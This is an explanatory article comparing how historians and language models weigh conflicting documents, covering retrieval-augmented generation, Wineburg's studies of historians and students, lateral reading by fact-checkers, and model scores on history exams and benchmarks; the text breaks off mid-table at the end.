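# Do Language Models Weigh Conflicting Sources the Way Historians Do?

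## What it means to weigh conflicting sources

Historians seldom have one complete record of an event, so they work from letters, diaries, newspapers and official papers, which often contradict each other. To decide what to believe, a historian asks who made each document and why, and whether independent accounts support it. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now do a version of the same job, because the systems around them search the web and supply them with documents that disagree. Whether they do it the way historians do is several questions, which a small example helps to separate.

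Suppose someone asks an assistant when Casio released the F-91W, a cheap digital watch, and it finds three documents. A page from Casio gives June 1989, while an old copy of the watch's Wikipedia article and a 2011 BBC article both give 1991. The watch came out in 1989, so two of the three documents are wrong, including the one from a respected news organisation. The BBC probably took its date from Wikipedia, where someone had entered the wrong year in March 2009. Wikipedia's editors didn't restore the right year until 2019, partly because the BBC article seemed to confirm the mistake.

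### How the documents reach the model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by writing a continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Any facts it has learned are stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge or, more loosely, its memory. This memory is limited to what the training text covered, and there is no easy way to check where a fact came from.

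Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around this by fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the system that gave the method its name. Its retriever turns the question and each passage in a collection into lists of numbers, then scores each passage by how closely its list matches the question's. Its generator, a language model, uses the question and a retrieved passage to write the answer. The collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

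The system also needs a way to combine several passages. One version uses a weighted sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z one of the retrieved passages. For each passage, the system multiplies the probability that the generator gives answer y after reading it by the retriever's weight for the passage, then adds up the results. If the retriever gives the Casio page a weight of 0.40, the Wikipedia article 0.35 and the BBC article 0.25, and the generator repeats the date in each passage, 1989 has a probability of 0.40 and 1991 has 0.60. Removing the BBC article as a copy and rescaling the other two weights to add up to one makes 1989 the more probable answer, at 0.53 to 0.47. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or where its author got the date, so it counts the copy in full.

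Current assistants mostly put all the retrieved text into the model's input together, as Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, and the model has to sort out the contradictions. They no longer use an explicit list of weights, so any weighing happens inside the model as it processes the text. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls this step knowledge integration and treats it as a separate component of RAG.

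An ordinary search engine leaves the user to weigh the sources. Someone looking for the watch's date would see three links with the sources' names, and could open each one, check when it was published and consider whether the BBC had verified the date. An assistant may instead give the user a single sentence with one year in it. The model can consider authors and dates only if the system passes them on, and a hundred-word excerpt from the middle of a web page can easily lack a byline.

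### The historian's terms

Much of the vocabulary for judging documents comes from research on history teaching. *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (Wineburg, 1991), which describes how historians and high school students read the same documents, uses "sourcing heuristic" for the habit of looking at a document's attribution before reading its text. *New Directions in Assessing Historical Thinking* lists sourcing, contextualization and corroboration as habits identified in Wineburg's work. *Historical Thinking* (Cowgill and Waring, 2017) adds close reading, which is attention to what a text records and how its author conveys the message.

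Sourcing means asking who made a document, when, for whom and why, and using the answers to judge its content. A DePaul University worksheet has students ask most of these questions, as well as how trustworthy the document is. In the case of the watch, sourcing favours Casio, because the company is in a position to know when it released its own product and has little reason to give a false year. Casio would be a much weaker source on whether the watch is better than a rival's, so the judgement depends on the claim as well as the author.

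Contextualization means placing a document in the time and circumstances of its making. A Truman Library chart for students (2019) describes documents as "products of particular points in time". The BBC article appeared more than twenty years after the watch and two years after the error entered Wikipedia, so it could have borrowed the error from there. A 1990 shop catalogue listing the watch would rule out 1991 as its release year, whoever printed the catalogue.

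Corroboration should mean checking a claim in one account against other accounts that do not depend on the first. Classroom definitions are usually looser. Cowgill and Waring describe corroboration as using additional sources to question, confirm or refute what a reader has taken from earlier ones, and the Truman Library chart has students ask whether the documents agree and, if not, why. Neither definition mentions independence, so the BBC article could count as corroboration for Wikipedia under both.

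Independence matters because independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake. If two outlets each get the year of an event wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and even then they will seldom give the same wrong year. If one copies the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, always with the same year.

To find out whether two accounts are independent, a reader needs their provenance, which is where a document or claim came from and through whose hands it passed. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines the provenance of data as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing" it, and lists judging reliability as one use. Lineage is the path from an original observation to the report the reader sees. The Wikipedia article and the BBC article probably share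 a lineage that runs back to the edit of March 2009, which would make them one piece of evidence.

Source reliability is how often a source's claims turn out to be true. It differs from fame and from credibility, which *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) defines, following communication research, as an attitude towards the entity a message comes from. Some credibility rests on general assumptions, for example about newspapers or governments, and some on what third parties report about the source, and either kind may be undeserved. Reliability is also an average over many claims, so an outlet that is right about nearly everything can still be wrong about a particular one.

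### Documents against documents, documents against memory

Researchers call a disagreement among a model's sources a knowledge conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inter-context conflicts, which are between documents in the input, as with the watch, from context-memory conflicts, which are between a document and what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which a text names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model's memory has Andy Jassy in the post. Xu and colleagues also describe conflicts within memory, where a model gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the same division.

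The historian's task resembles the conflict between documents, but a model's memory also affects how it handles that conflict. A model trained on text from before 2019 may well have learned 1991 as the year of the watch, and a later model may have learned 1989. If a model that learned 1989 reads the three documents and answers 1989, the answer alone does not show whether it weighed the documents or ignored them.

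Researchers therefore try to establish what a model has already learned. *ReCon* (2026) first asks the question without any documents, records the model's answer, and then chooses which evidence to supply. If all the evidence contradicts the recorded answer, the conflict is between the documents and the model's memory. Models have learned different things, so the same page can contradict one model's memory and agree with another's. Schuster and colleagues keep memory out by asking about fictional people, places and organisations, on which a model should have nothing stored.

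Conflicts also have different causes, which affect what a good answer looks like. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts conflicts between documents into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. The year 1991 is false. An old article that names Jassy was right when it appeared, so the reader only needs to check its date. Liu and Roth mention a question about George Washington that leads to a page on the president and a page on a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Both pages are correct, so it would be a mistake to discard the less authoritative one. On a question such as whether animals should have legal rights, the sources may differ in their values, and ranking them by reliability won't produce the answer.

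### Five behaviours that can come apart

"Weighing sources" covers at least five things that a model may or may not do.

One part of weighing conflicting sources is noticing that they conflict. Suppose the first of three documents gives the correct date, 1989, and the other two give 1991. A model can take 1989 from the first document and be right without noticing the conflict, and the user then never learns that the other documents disagree. A model may also notice the conflict and not mention it, so a researcher who wants to know whether it noticed has to ask about the conflict directly.

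A model recognises the better source if it can name it when asked. Schuster and colleagues asked models, for example, whether an invented newspaper or an invented private person deserves the higher credibility rating. A model uses that knowledge if it affects the answer to the user's question. A researcher can check for this by swapping only the names on the documents, so that the page giving 1991 carries Casio's name and the BBC article gives 1989. If the model's answers do not change at all, the names had no effect on them, even if the model can talk sensibly about sources.

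Discounting copies means treating a source and the documents that copy it as one piece of evidence. A model could correctly rank Casio above the BBC and the BBC above Wikipedia, and still answer 1991 because two documents give that answer. It would also need some sign that one document copied the other. Writers often don't mention that they took a fact from Wikipedia, and then the only signs may be a shared mistake and the order of publication.

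The last behaviour is saying when the evidence does not settle the question. If the only sources were two anonymous, undated forum posts instead of the three documents, one giving 1989 and the other 1991, a careful historian would report both years and decline to choose. Researchers call this abstention. A model that always declines has not shown any judgement, and neither has one that always picks a year, so a test of abstention needs some cases that the evidence settles and some that it does not.

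### Matching answers and matching reasoning

A model can reach the same answer as a historian without weighing the sources as a historian would. It might answer 1989 from the three documents about the watch because it has memorised the year, or because it favours the first document, the passage worded most like the question, the earliest date, or any page with a company's name on it. All of these methods look like good judgement on this question, but changing the case would reveal the differences. If the Casio page came last, a model that favours the first document would no longer pick it. If the question were about a company's own safety record, favouring the company's page would be a poor way to judge.

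The claim that models give the same answers as historians is therefore separate from the claim that they reason as historians do. A researcher can test the first by comparing both groups' answers to a set of cases. Testing the second is harder, because the researcher must either vary the cases so that different ways of reasoning lead to different answers, or find some way to observe the reasoning.

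One way to observe how people weigh sources is the think-aloud protocol, in which they say what they are thinking while they read. Wineburg values the method because it gives access to the steps of thought as well as the outcome, and because people report their thoughts as they have them. Many language models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That text looks like a think-aloud protocol, but a remark in it about a document's author does not prove that the author affected the answer. A more direct check is to swap the authors' names between documents and see whether the answer changes.

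Good reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. A historian who had only the Wikipedia article and the BBC article, with no sign of a link between them, could reasonably conclude 1991. A model that reached 1991 by the same reasoning would also be wrong about the watch. Someone who only wants the date needs the right answer, but someone who plans to rely on a model for documents that nobody has checked has more reason to care how it reasons, since a shortcut that works on one set of documents can fail on the next.

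## How historians and students read conflicting documents

Much of what researchers know about how historians weigh documents goes back to one small study from 1991. Wineburg, an educational psychologist, asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud as they read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War on 19 April 1775. British troops on their way to seize military stores at Concord met a company of colonists on the green at Lexington. Eight colonists died in the shooting, and the documents disagree about who fired first.

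Six of the historians had doctorates and two were still working towards theirs. Wineburg deliberately chose historians with different specialities. Four were Americanists, while others, such as a medievalist and a specialist in Japanese history, knew little about the Revolution beyond what they remembered from school. The students were academically strong. They averaged 1227 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, had all taken four years of history, and did significantly better than a national sample on questions from a standard history examination.

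Each reader also ranked the eight documents by how much they trusted them as historical sources. A companion paper, *Historical Problem Solving* (Wineburg, 1991), covers the same task and the readers' judgements of pictures of the battle. Cowgill and Waring reused the documents in 2017 and print all eight.

| Document | Date | Account of the first shots |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from Joseph Warren, president of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress | April 1775 | The British fired on a company that was already dispersing |
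| Sworn statement of 34 minutemen (colonial militia) | April 1775 | The British fired while the company's backs were turned |
| Diary of John Barker, a British lieutenant | April 1775 | The colonists fired one or two shots as the British came near |
| *London Gazette* | June 1775 | The colonists fired from behind a wall and from houses |
| Diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale College | August 1775 | Major Pitcairn, a British commander, believed the colonists fired first but did not see who did |
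| Narrative by Jeremy Lister, a British ensign | 1782 | The colonists fired, then ran behind a wall |
| *April Morning*, a novel by Howard Fast | 1961 | A shot came from somewhere out of sight, then a British soldier fired |
| High school textbook | 1963 | The colonists stood their ground and the English fired a volley |

The documents outnumber the independent witnesses. Warren's letter summarizes sworn statements that he sent with it, probably including the minutemen's. The *Gazette* took its account from British commanders' letters. Stiles got his account from a governor, who had heard it from a Mr Brown, who had heard it from Pitcairn. Counting the documents on each side would therefore be a poor way to settle who fired first, even if neither side's soldiers had a reason to blame the other.

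### Who wrote it, and the trouble with the textbook

The historians looked at a document's attribution before reading its text 98% of the time, and the students did so 31% of the time. Wineburg found that most of the students treated the author's name as just the last piece of information on the page.

The two groups also disagreed about the textbook. The historians ranked it last, below the novel. The textbook contradicts the first-hand accounts from both sides, none of which describes the minutemen as standing their ground or barring the way. The historians also noticed that its wording favours the colonists. It first calls them "embattled farmers", then "rebels" in quotation marks, and finally patriots without quotation marks, and it calls the shooting an "atrocity". The medievalist, whom Wineburg identifies as FA, remarked, "They are not rebels because that's in quotes."

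A student whom Wineburg calls Darrel ranked the textbook first. He had perfect grades, was taking a college-level course in American history, and had the habits that reading researchers look for, such as summarising each paragraph and rereading when he lost the meaning. He thought the textbook was "just reporting the facts". Another student called it "straight information". None of the students commented on the changing names for the colonists or asked why the author had put "rebels" in quotation marks.

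Noting a document's author helps only if the reader remembers it later. One student began the extract from Fast's novel by saying that he couldn't really believe it and that the details would be off. By the last document, his account of the battle included details from the novel. A historian of America nearly made the same mistake. When he read that the colonists were drawn up in "regular order", he remembered another description of their formation and turned back to find it. When he saw that it came from the novel, he burst out laughing and rejected it.

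### Two readings of the Warren letter

Warren addressed his letter to the inhabitants of Great Britain and sent it to Benjamin Franklin, who represented the colonists in London. In it, he calls the shootings "marks of ministerial vengeance against this colony" and says Massachusetts was punished for refusing, "with her sister colonies, a submission to slavery". He then professes loyalty to the king.

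JM, a specialist in Native American history who knew the colonial period well, stopped at the phrase about the sister colonies. He recalled a book by the historian Jack Rakove on how hard it was to get the colonies to hold together, and took the phrase as an appeal to the other colonies, although there is no mention of disunity in the letter. The letter would also circulate in places such as Baltimore and Savannah, where readers might feel that an attack on Massachusetts was an attack on them.

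FA, the medievalist, observed that the letter encourages loyalty to the king while saying that "the government has messed up", and that the crown and its government are different things. A British reader could therefore take the colonists' side without turning against the king.

Both historians asked whom Warren wanted to persuade and what he wanted those people to do, and used that purpose to explain his wording. Wineburg calls what they found the subtext, which includes both what authors intend and what they unintentionally reveal about themselves. A third historian, TP, who studied seventeenth-century England, noticed that Warren never describes the colonists as armed. In the letter, they are "just inhabitants". She summed up his message as "we are as innocent as lambs".

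Warren could want sympathy and still be right about who fired the first shot. But he had an obvious motive to say that the British fired first and to make the colonists look harmless, so his word alone is weak evidence on either point, and both need checking against other sources. The same applies to Barker and Lister, who had a motive to say the opposite.

### How much depends on knowledge

Knowledge of names and dates can't account for the difference in how the historians and students read. Wineburg gave both groups a short quiz on the Revolution, with questions such as "What was Fort Ticonderoga?", and FA answered only a third of it. Two of the students did better than one of the historians, and another historian got only one more answer right than most of the students.

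Wineburg attributes the difference between the students and the historians to their beliefs about what a text is. The students thought of texts as containers of information, rarely compared one account with another, and became flustered when accounts conflicted. The historians thought of texts as written by people for a purpose. He compares the students to jurors, who can only listen to testimony, and the historians to prosecutors, who can question the witnesses.

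The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of beliefs from the other differences between a professional historian and a teenager. FA had read political documents for years, and had presumably encountered other people who professed loyalty to a king while attacking his advisers. That experience is also a kind of knowledge, though a quiz on the Revolution wouldn't measure it. JM's point about colonial unity required specific knowledge, and FA didn't make that point.

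Specialist training can also mislead. In his diary, Stiles calls the colonists "peasants". MB, the specialist in Japanese history, took this as a sign of class feeling, and so did CT, a historian from the pilot study. Wineburg wondered whether they were reading Marxist ideas into a text from 1775, but left the question open. According to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the word could simply mean someone who worked the land, although it had been an insult since at least 1550. CT also mistook Stiles, a Congregationalist, for an Episcopalian.

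Wineburg returned to the question of knowledge in *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998), which compares how two history professors read seven documents to work out what Lincoln thought about race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, and the other worked on a different part of American history. Three of the documents were by Lincoln, and they seem to conflict. In his 1858 debate with Stephen Douglas, for instance, he said he did not intend to bring about political and social equality between the races, but also said that black people had the same natural rights as white people.

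The specialist identified the main issues within four minutes, while the other historian needed 43 minutes and was confused for much of that time. He admitted ignorance or puzzlement 21 times, compared with the specialist's seven, and referred back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with three. His turning point was the fifth document, by a writer who argued that God had meant Africans to be slaves. He went back through the earlier documents to see whether Lincoln ever used God in that way, and found that Lincoln based his case against slavery on natural rights and the Declaration of Independence, mentioning God only when stressing what people had in common. The specialist had started with a view close to this one.

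The skill can therefore partly make up for missing knowledge, at least for a professor of American history with time to reread. These figures come from two people, so they are weak evidence about historians in general. But they show that counting careful-looking behaviour is a bad way to measure expertise, because a marking scheme that gave a point for every cross-reference and every admission of doubt would have scored the specialist well below his colleague.

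The specialist suggested that Lincoln meant free men when he wrote of people "capable of thinking as white men", and proposed checking whether abolitionists of the time used the same wording. If they did, the phrase would be weaker evidence against Lincoln. In an earlier study, fourteen college students training to be teachers had read the same documents. Some took Lincoln's words at face value, while others explained the contradictions with modern ideas such as speechwriters and spin doctors.

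### Teachers, students and whether the habit can be taught

Cowgill and Waring repeated part of the Lexington study with seven social studies teachers and six students at a highly ranked high school in the south-eastern United States. The students had all passed the Advanced Placement examination in American history, which requires an essay based on documents. The study tests whether good students and their teachers consider a document's source without being told to. It included no historians, so it can't confirm what Wineburg found about them.

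The thirteen readers almost never considered a document's attribution before reading its text. Each read eight documents, for a total of 104 chances, and the researchers recorded only three cases, all by teachers. One teacher noticed that Barker was a lieutenant, said "That makes sense", and read on without using the fact. Most of the attributions come after the text, so a reader has to skip ahead to find them. One student thought Lister's narrative was a colonist's until he reached the end and saw that the author was a British officer. He admitted that he should have read the citation first. He was also puzzled by how the narrator's father in the novel could have died in the Revolution if the book came out in 1961.

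The teachers were better at using the attribution once they had seen it. One questioned the minutemen's statement because they had waited five days to swear to it, long enough to agree on a story. He said of Stiles's diary, "This is like 5th party in", meaning that the account had passed through too many people. Another teacher worried that the account could have changed along the way. These comments on the diary come closer to tracing a claim's lineage than anything else the study reports.

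Both groups compared documents more readily than they considered where the documents came from. They checked the accounts against each other on who fired first, how many people died or were hurt, and when the fighting began. Several linked the one wounded British soldier in the *Gazette* to the wounded man Lister names as Johnson. Nobody reached a firm conclusion about the first shot, which seems right given the evidence.

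Comparing sources could also mislead students. The researchers showed everyone three paintings of the battle, without names or dates, and asked which was the most accurate. Five of the six students picked one from 1886, in which a defiant militia exchanges fire with the British across a bridge. Two of them pointed out that the documents mention a bridge. The *Gazette* does mention two bridges, but they were beyond Concord, several miles from Lexington Green. These two students had matched the painting to the documents without checking where the bridges were.

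A classroom trial gives better evidence that students can learn to do this. Reisman (2012), in *Reading Like a Historian*, followed 236 eleventh-grade students in five San Francisco high schools for six months. Some classes questioned conflicting documents and tried to reconcile them, while a control group had ordinary history lessons. The first group did significantly better at historical thinking, at applying it to present-day issues, at factual knowledge and at general reading comprehension. The study was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so other differences between the classes may explain part of the result.

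Each lesson began with about ten minutes of background. Students then spent half an hour on the documents and ten minutes in discussion, according to *How to Teach Students to Think Like Historians*, Thurtell's account of a 2011 talk by Reisman. Teachers modelled the method by reading documents aloud and saying what they were thinking. The worksheets named each skill as students practised it.

Thurtell reports that students improved less at corroboration and contextualization than at other skills, and that struggling readers did not improve at applying historical thinking to present-day issues. Reisman also timed how much of the class discussion was real argument, which she defined as at least four minutes in which three or more student contributions backed claims with evidence. Only 32 to 54 minutes qualified, out of 1,000 to 1,800 minutes of discussion. It seems easier to teach students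 to ask who wrote a document than to get them to work through several documents that disagree.

### When a contradiction makes readers look at the source

Contradictions sometimes lead people without training in history to pay attention to sources. Braasch, Rouet, Vibert and Britt studied this in 2012 with short texts containing two statements that might conflict. For example, one source might say that the latest show at the Paris opera was a huge success, and another that it was a total failure. Readers who haven't seen the show can't tell from their own knowledge which is right, so knowing who is speaking becomes useful.

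*Conflicting but close*, a later study of contradictions and memory, summarizes the researchers' finding that contradictions prompt readers to remember which source made which claim. The researchers call their explanation the discrepancy-induced source comprehension model. In this model, a reader who notices that two statements conflict turns to their sources to make sense of the disagreement.

Wineburg's historians, by contrast, sourced out of habit, looking at the author before they could know whether the document contradicted anything. This habit helps when a false document comes first or is the only one, because the reader then has no contradiction to prompt checking. A contradiction also prompts checking only if the reader notices it. Wineburg's students had eight documents that plainly disagreed about the first shot and still sourced less than a third of the time. Two clashing sentences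 in a short text are much easier to spot than a clash between a letter and a diary several pages apart.

Information about sources can change what readers believe as well as what they remember. *Readers' Processing and Use of Source Information* (2019) presented readers with conflicting scientific claims from sources that differed in trustworthiness, and varied how useful the source information was for explaining the conflict. Readers agreed more strongly with the more trustworthy source than a control group did.

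### Historians on the web

Historians work mostly with printed documents in archives, which differ from web pages. In *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, working paper 2017; shorter journal article 2019), ten history professors, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford first-year students judged live websites while thinking aloud. They could click on anything and search the web. Wineburg told Stanford News (2017) that he had expected the historians and the students to be experts, since "historians sleuth for a living".

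In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare two articles on bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, which split off in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has perhaps 200 to 500 members. Another task asked who was behind minimumwage.com, which presents itself as a project of a research institute but comes from a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In the last, participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over teacher tenure. Wineburg and McGrew scored the quality of the conclusions:

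| Mean score | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| minimumwage.com (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Funding of the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable than the College. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven historians commented on the list of references under the College's article, and several took it as a reason to trust the site. They were looking for evidence of scholarship, as they would in a printed article, but anyone can add a list of references to a web page.

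The fact-checkers left the page after a few seconds and opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Wineburg told Education Week (2021) that fact-checkers "learn about a site by leaving it". Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its contents and appearance.

One fact-checker looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds before going to the "About" page, where she found the institute's name. Its own website described it as a non-profit research organisation, which she called "profoundly not helpful". She searched for its name, read the snippets, skipped the first four results, and opened an entry on the reference site SourceWatch, which called the institute a front group for a public relations firm. She then followed the entry's citation to a radio story about a *New York Times*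 reporter who had gone to the institute's address and seen no sign that it had an office. The search took a little over two minutes.

She had traced the claim back to someone who had gone to look, as a historian tries to do with a chain of hearsay such as Stiles's. Lateral reading works only if the other pages are independent of the first. One historian tried it on the same site, but her search returned a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to judging the site by its own research reports.

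Her trouble was partly with searching, and several historians had never learned basic techniques such as putting a phrase in quotation marks. Another historian was asked who had paid for the lawsuit. He went to the primary source, as he had been trained to do and as would be sensible when beginning a history of the case, and spent nearly three minutes reading the court filing, which didn't name the funder.

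These results don't show that historians are bad at judging sources in general. Wineburg and McGrew concede that everyone would have done better with an hour for each task, and historians normally have far longer than that. Wineburg and McGrew also chose the sites, and two of the sites hid or played down their sponsors' aims, which suited the fact-checkers because they investigate such things for a living. Two of the ten historians read much like the fact-checkers. But an AI search assistant usually has to judge an unfamiliar page quickly, so the fact-checkers are the better example for it to follow.

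### The historian as a standard for language models

The Lexington study compares how historians and students read, but it had no established answer to who fired first, so it can't show that the historians' habits lead to true conclusions more often than the students' do. In the website study, where the tasks had checkable answers, most of the historians did poorly. The case for using historians as a standard therefore depends more on the reasons behind their habits than on a record of accuracy.

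Those reasons strongly support some of the habits. A claim about the first shot deserves less trust when it comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and a detail from a novel should stay out of an account of the battle. It is reasonable to expect a language model to consider authorship and purpose, keep track of which document a claim came from, and compare accounts before accepting one. The historians' practice of reading the attribution first does not apply directly to a model, which takes in all its input before it begins to answer. A fair equivalent is to swap the documents' attributions and see whether the model's answer changes.

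None of the studies measured whether readers gave less weight to accounts copied from one another or from a common source, even though the Lexington documents include several. Models should still be tested on whether they consider if sources are independent, but these studies provide no human score for comparison.

These studies also don't establish when a reader should withhold judgement. The second Lincoln historian put off judgement for most of an hour and then reached an interpretation. No one tested how much evidence he would have needed, or whether other historians would have stopped at the same point. The rankings of the Lexington documents don't provide numerical weights, so we can't tell from them how much less to believe a textbook ranked below a novel.

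The setting also affects what we can fairly expect of a model. Wineburg points out that historians in an archive don't find a neat set of excerpts, each with an explanatory line at the top. They have to find the documents, and they can look for more. A model given a fixed set of excerpts is in the same position as the readers in his studies and can't consult other sources. A model that can search the web is able to, so a test of it should check whether it looks up the source elsewhere, as fact-checkers do.

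The three studies included eight, two and ten historians, too few to reliably estimate how often historians do any of these things or how much they differ from each other. Scored school assessments of historical thinking offer ready-made questions, but they measure students. Anyone who wants to claim that a model matches historians will need to give the same documents to a larger group of historians and record how much those historians disagree.

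## Language models on history examinations and research tasks

History examinations are a convenient test for language models because the questions and marking schemes already exist and many students have sat the same papers. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) used the *Matura*, which Polish students take at the end of secondary school. They gave the official history papers from 2023 to 2025 to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

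Each exam paper has 36 to 39 questions, most about texts, maps, photographs or tables, and ends with an essay of at least 600 words. The models answered every short question three times. They also wrote on all three essay topics, although a student would choose only one. An experienced *Matura* examiner checked the marking against the official guidelines.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the students averaged 44.1%. Even GPT-4o, the weakest of the eight models, ranked at the 94th percentile or higher each year. The models did best on questions that combined a picture with a text, which included many of the questions students found hardest.

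The exam papers and official answers are online, so some models may have been trained on them, which researchers call contamination. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 85.4% on the 2025 paper and 84.4% on the 2023 one.

### Where the models lost marks

The models scored zero on 215 of their 2,688 short answers. Trzoss and colleagues reviewed these questions and found two recurring faults. One, which they call source decontextualization, occurs when a model reasons from the content of a source when it should treat the source as an object of historical analysis. For example, a historian with two undated letters would consider who wrote each one and what the writer could have known, while a model making this error would compare only their contents.

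Trzoss and colleagues give an example from the 2024 paper, in which students read two fragments of a chronicle and decided which one described later events. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered correctly. The other six models failed in all three attempts, which Trzoss and colleagues attribute to the models comparing the contents of the fragments without considering the author's context.

The example doesn't fit the label very well. The question was about when the events happened, and it required students to justify their answer with information from both fragments, so they had to use the contents. A model could also have failed because it didn't recognise the events, or because it recognised them but got their order wrong.

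A question from the 2025 paper tests sourcing more directly, by requiring models to pick the oldest of three quoted documents. The models identified the documents by name but often couldn't put them in order. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.4 did so once in three attempts. The other four models never did, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best overall score.

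These are only two of 112 questions. GPT-5.4 could order the events in the chronicle but usually not the documents, and Grok 4 could order the documents but not the events. A model that generally ignored authors would probably have failed both questions, so gaps in knowledge about particular texts seem at least as likely to explain the failures.

The other fault, temporal disorientation, is putting events or people in the wrong period. In one question, the model must decide whether a second source describes what became of the military formation that a treaty set up. Models often identified the right people or ideas but placed them at the wrong time. A reader who makes this mistake with a document can't judge whether its author could have known what happened.

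Seven of the eight models scored close to full marks on the essays, so the marks did little to distinguish them. Some topics gave a thesis that students should reject or accept only in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. The models often defended the thesis anyway, and GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of its essays on these topics. Arguing the wrong side hardly affected the marks, with those essays averaging 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays that argued the right side.

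Newer models were mostly worse at challenging the thesis in the question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it in 78% of these essays and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33%, and OpenAI's and Google's newer models also did so less often than their older ones. These percentages appear to come from only nine essays per model. Historians also disagree about why states decline, so an essay that defends the thesis could deserve a high mark. But a high mark is not evidence that the model checked the question's claim before agreeing with it.

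### Tests written by historians

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test, ProHist-Bench, which covers the examinations that selected officials in imperial China for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote its 400 questions and 10,891 scoring criteria, about 27 per question. A model earns points for each criterion it meets and loses points for faults such as inventing a source. Its score is its net points as a percentage of the points available.

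Gao and colleagues tested 18 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored highest on the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, with 28.1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, and GPT-5.2 scored 11.1, or 14.1 when it reasoned before answering. Models scored far higher on essays in the style of the old examinations, where Qwen3-Max reached 87.1. They mostly followed the required form, although one model scored zero on an essay for breaking the rules on format or forbidden names.

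The low scores partly reflect how much detail the criteria demand. In a comparison group of about twenty history professors and doctoral students, those working from memory averaged 29.3 and those with reference works averaged 60.7, while the best models reached about 34. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled its score from 13 to 26 when the prompt told it to cover what happened, why, when, where and how, and who was involved.

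A version of DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers, and its marking could have favoured the version of DeepSeek-R1 among the models tested. On a sample of 50 answers, the marks it gave agreed fairly well with those of historians, with an average correlation of 0.77.

ProHist-Bench mostly tests recall. About 59% of its criteria are for stating facts, 7% are for reasoning from evidence, and less than 1% are for what Gao and colleagues call viewpoint integration. Most models met between 2% and 12% of the viewpoint-integration criteria, and the best met 23%. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are poor at resolving conflicting historical records.

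That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. They define these criteria as presenting mainstream academic views and connecting the views of different scholars, so a model can fail just by not knowing the modern literature. They also discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently, which may well include those where the records conflict most.

In a further experiment, the models received passages from Chinese Wikipedia, but their scores did not consistently improve. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 27.4 with ten passages to 25.5 with a hundred. Reference works helped the historians much more, but the historians could presumably choose suitable ones. The reference answers draw on 125 specialist works and primary sources, for which an encyclopedia is a poor substitute.

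*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on handling sources. Its test, HistBench, has 414 questions that draw on manuscripts, inscriptions, maps and recordings in 29 languages. Of these, 306 require an exact answer, such as a name or a date, and 108 are multiple choice.

With web search, OpenAI's o3 answered 32.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 18.6%. The researchers also built HistAgent, a system that gives GPT-4o tools for reading manuscripts, translating, and searching scholarly literature. It answered about 28% correctly on the first attempt and 36.5% within two attempts.

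The scores are low partly because Qiu and colleagues removed every question that more than two existing models could solve without the supporting materials. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

HistAgent searches academic sources before the general web. This is a sensible rule, but the designers chose it, not the model. For 100 of the answers, the question writers checked whether the cited sources were reliable and whether the right answer could have been a coincidence. These checks are better evidence of how a system reached its answers than the overall score.

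The three tests include questions of very different kinds:

| Test | Question | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| *Matura*, 2025 | Which of three quoted documents is the oldest? | Identifying and dating sources |
| *Matura*, 2023 | Do two sources come from the same propaganda campaign in communist Poland? | Working out who made each source and why |
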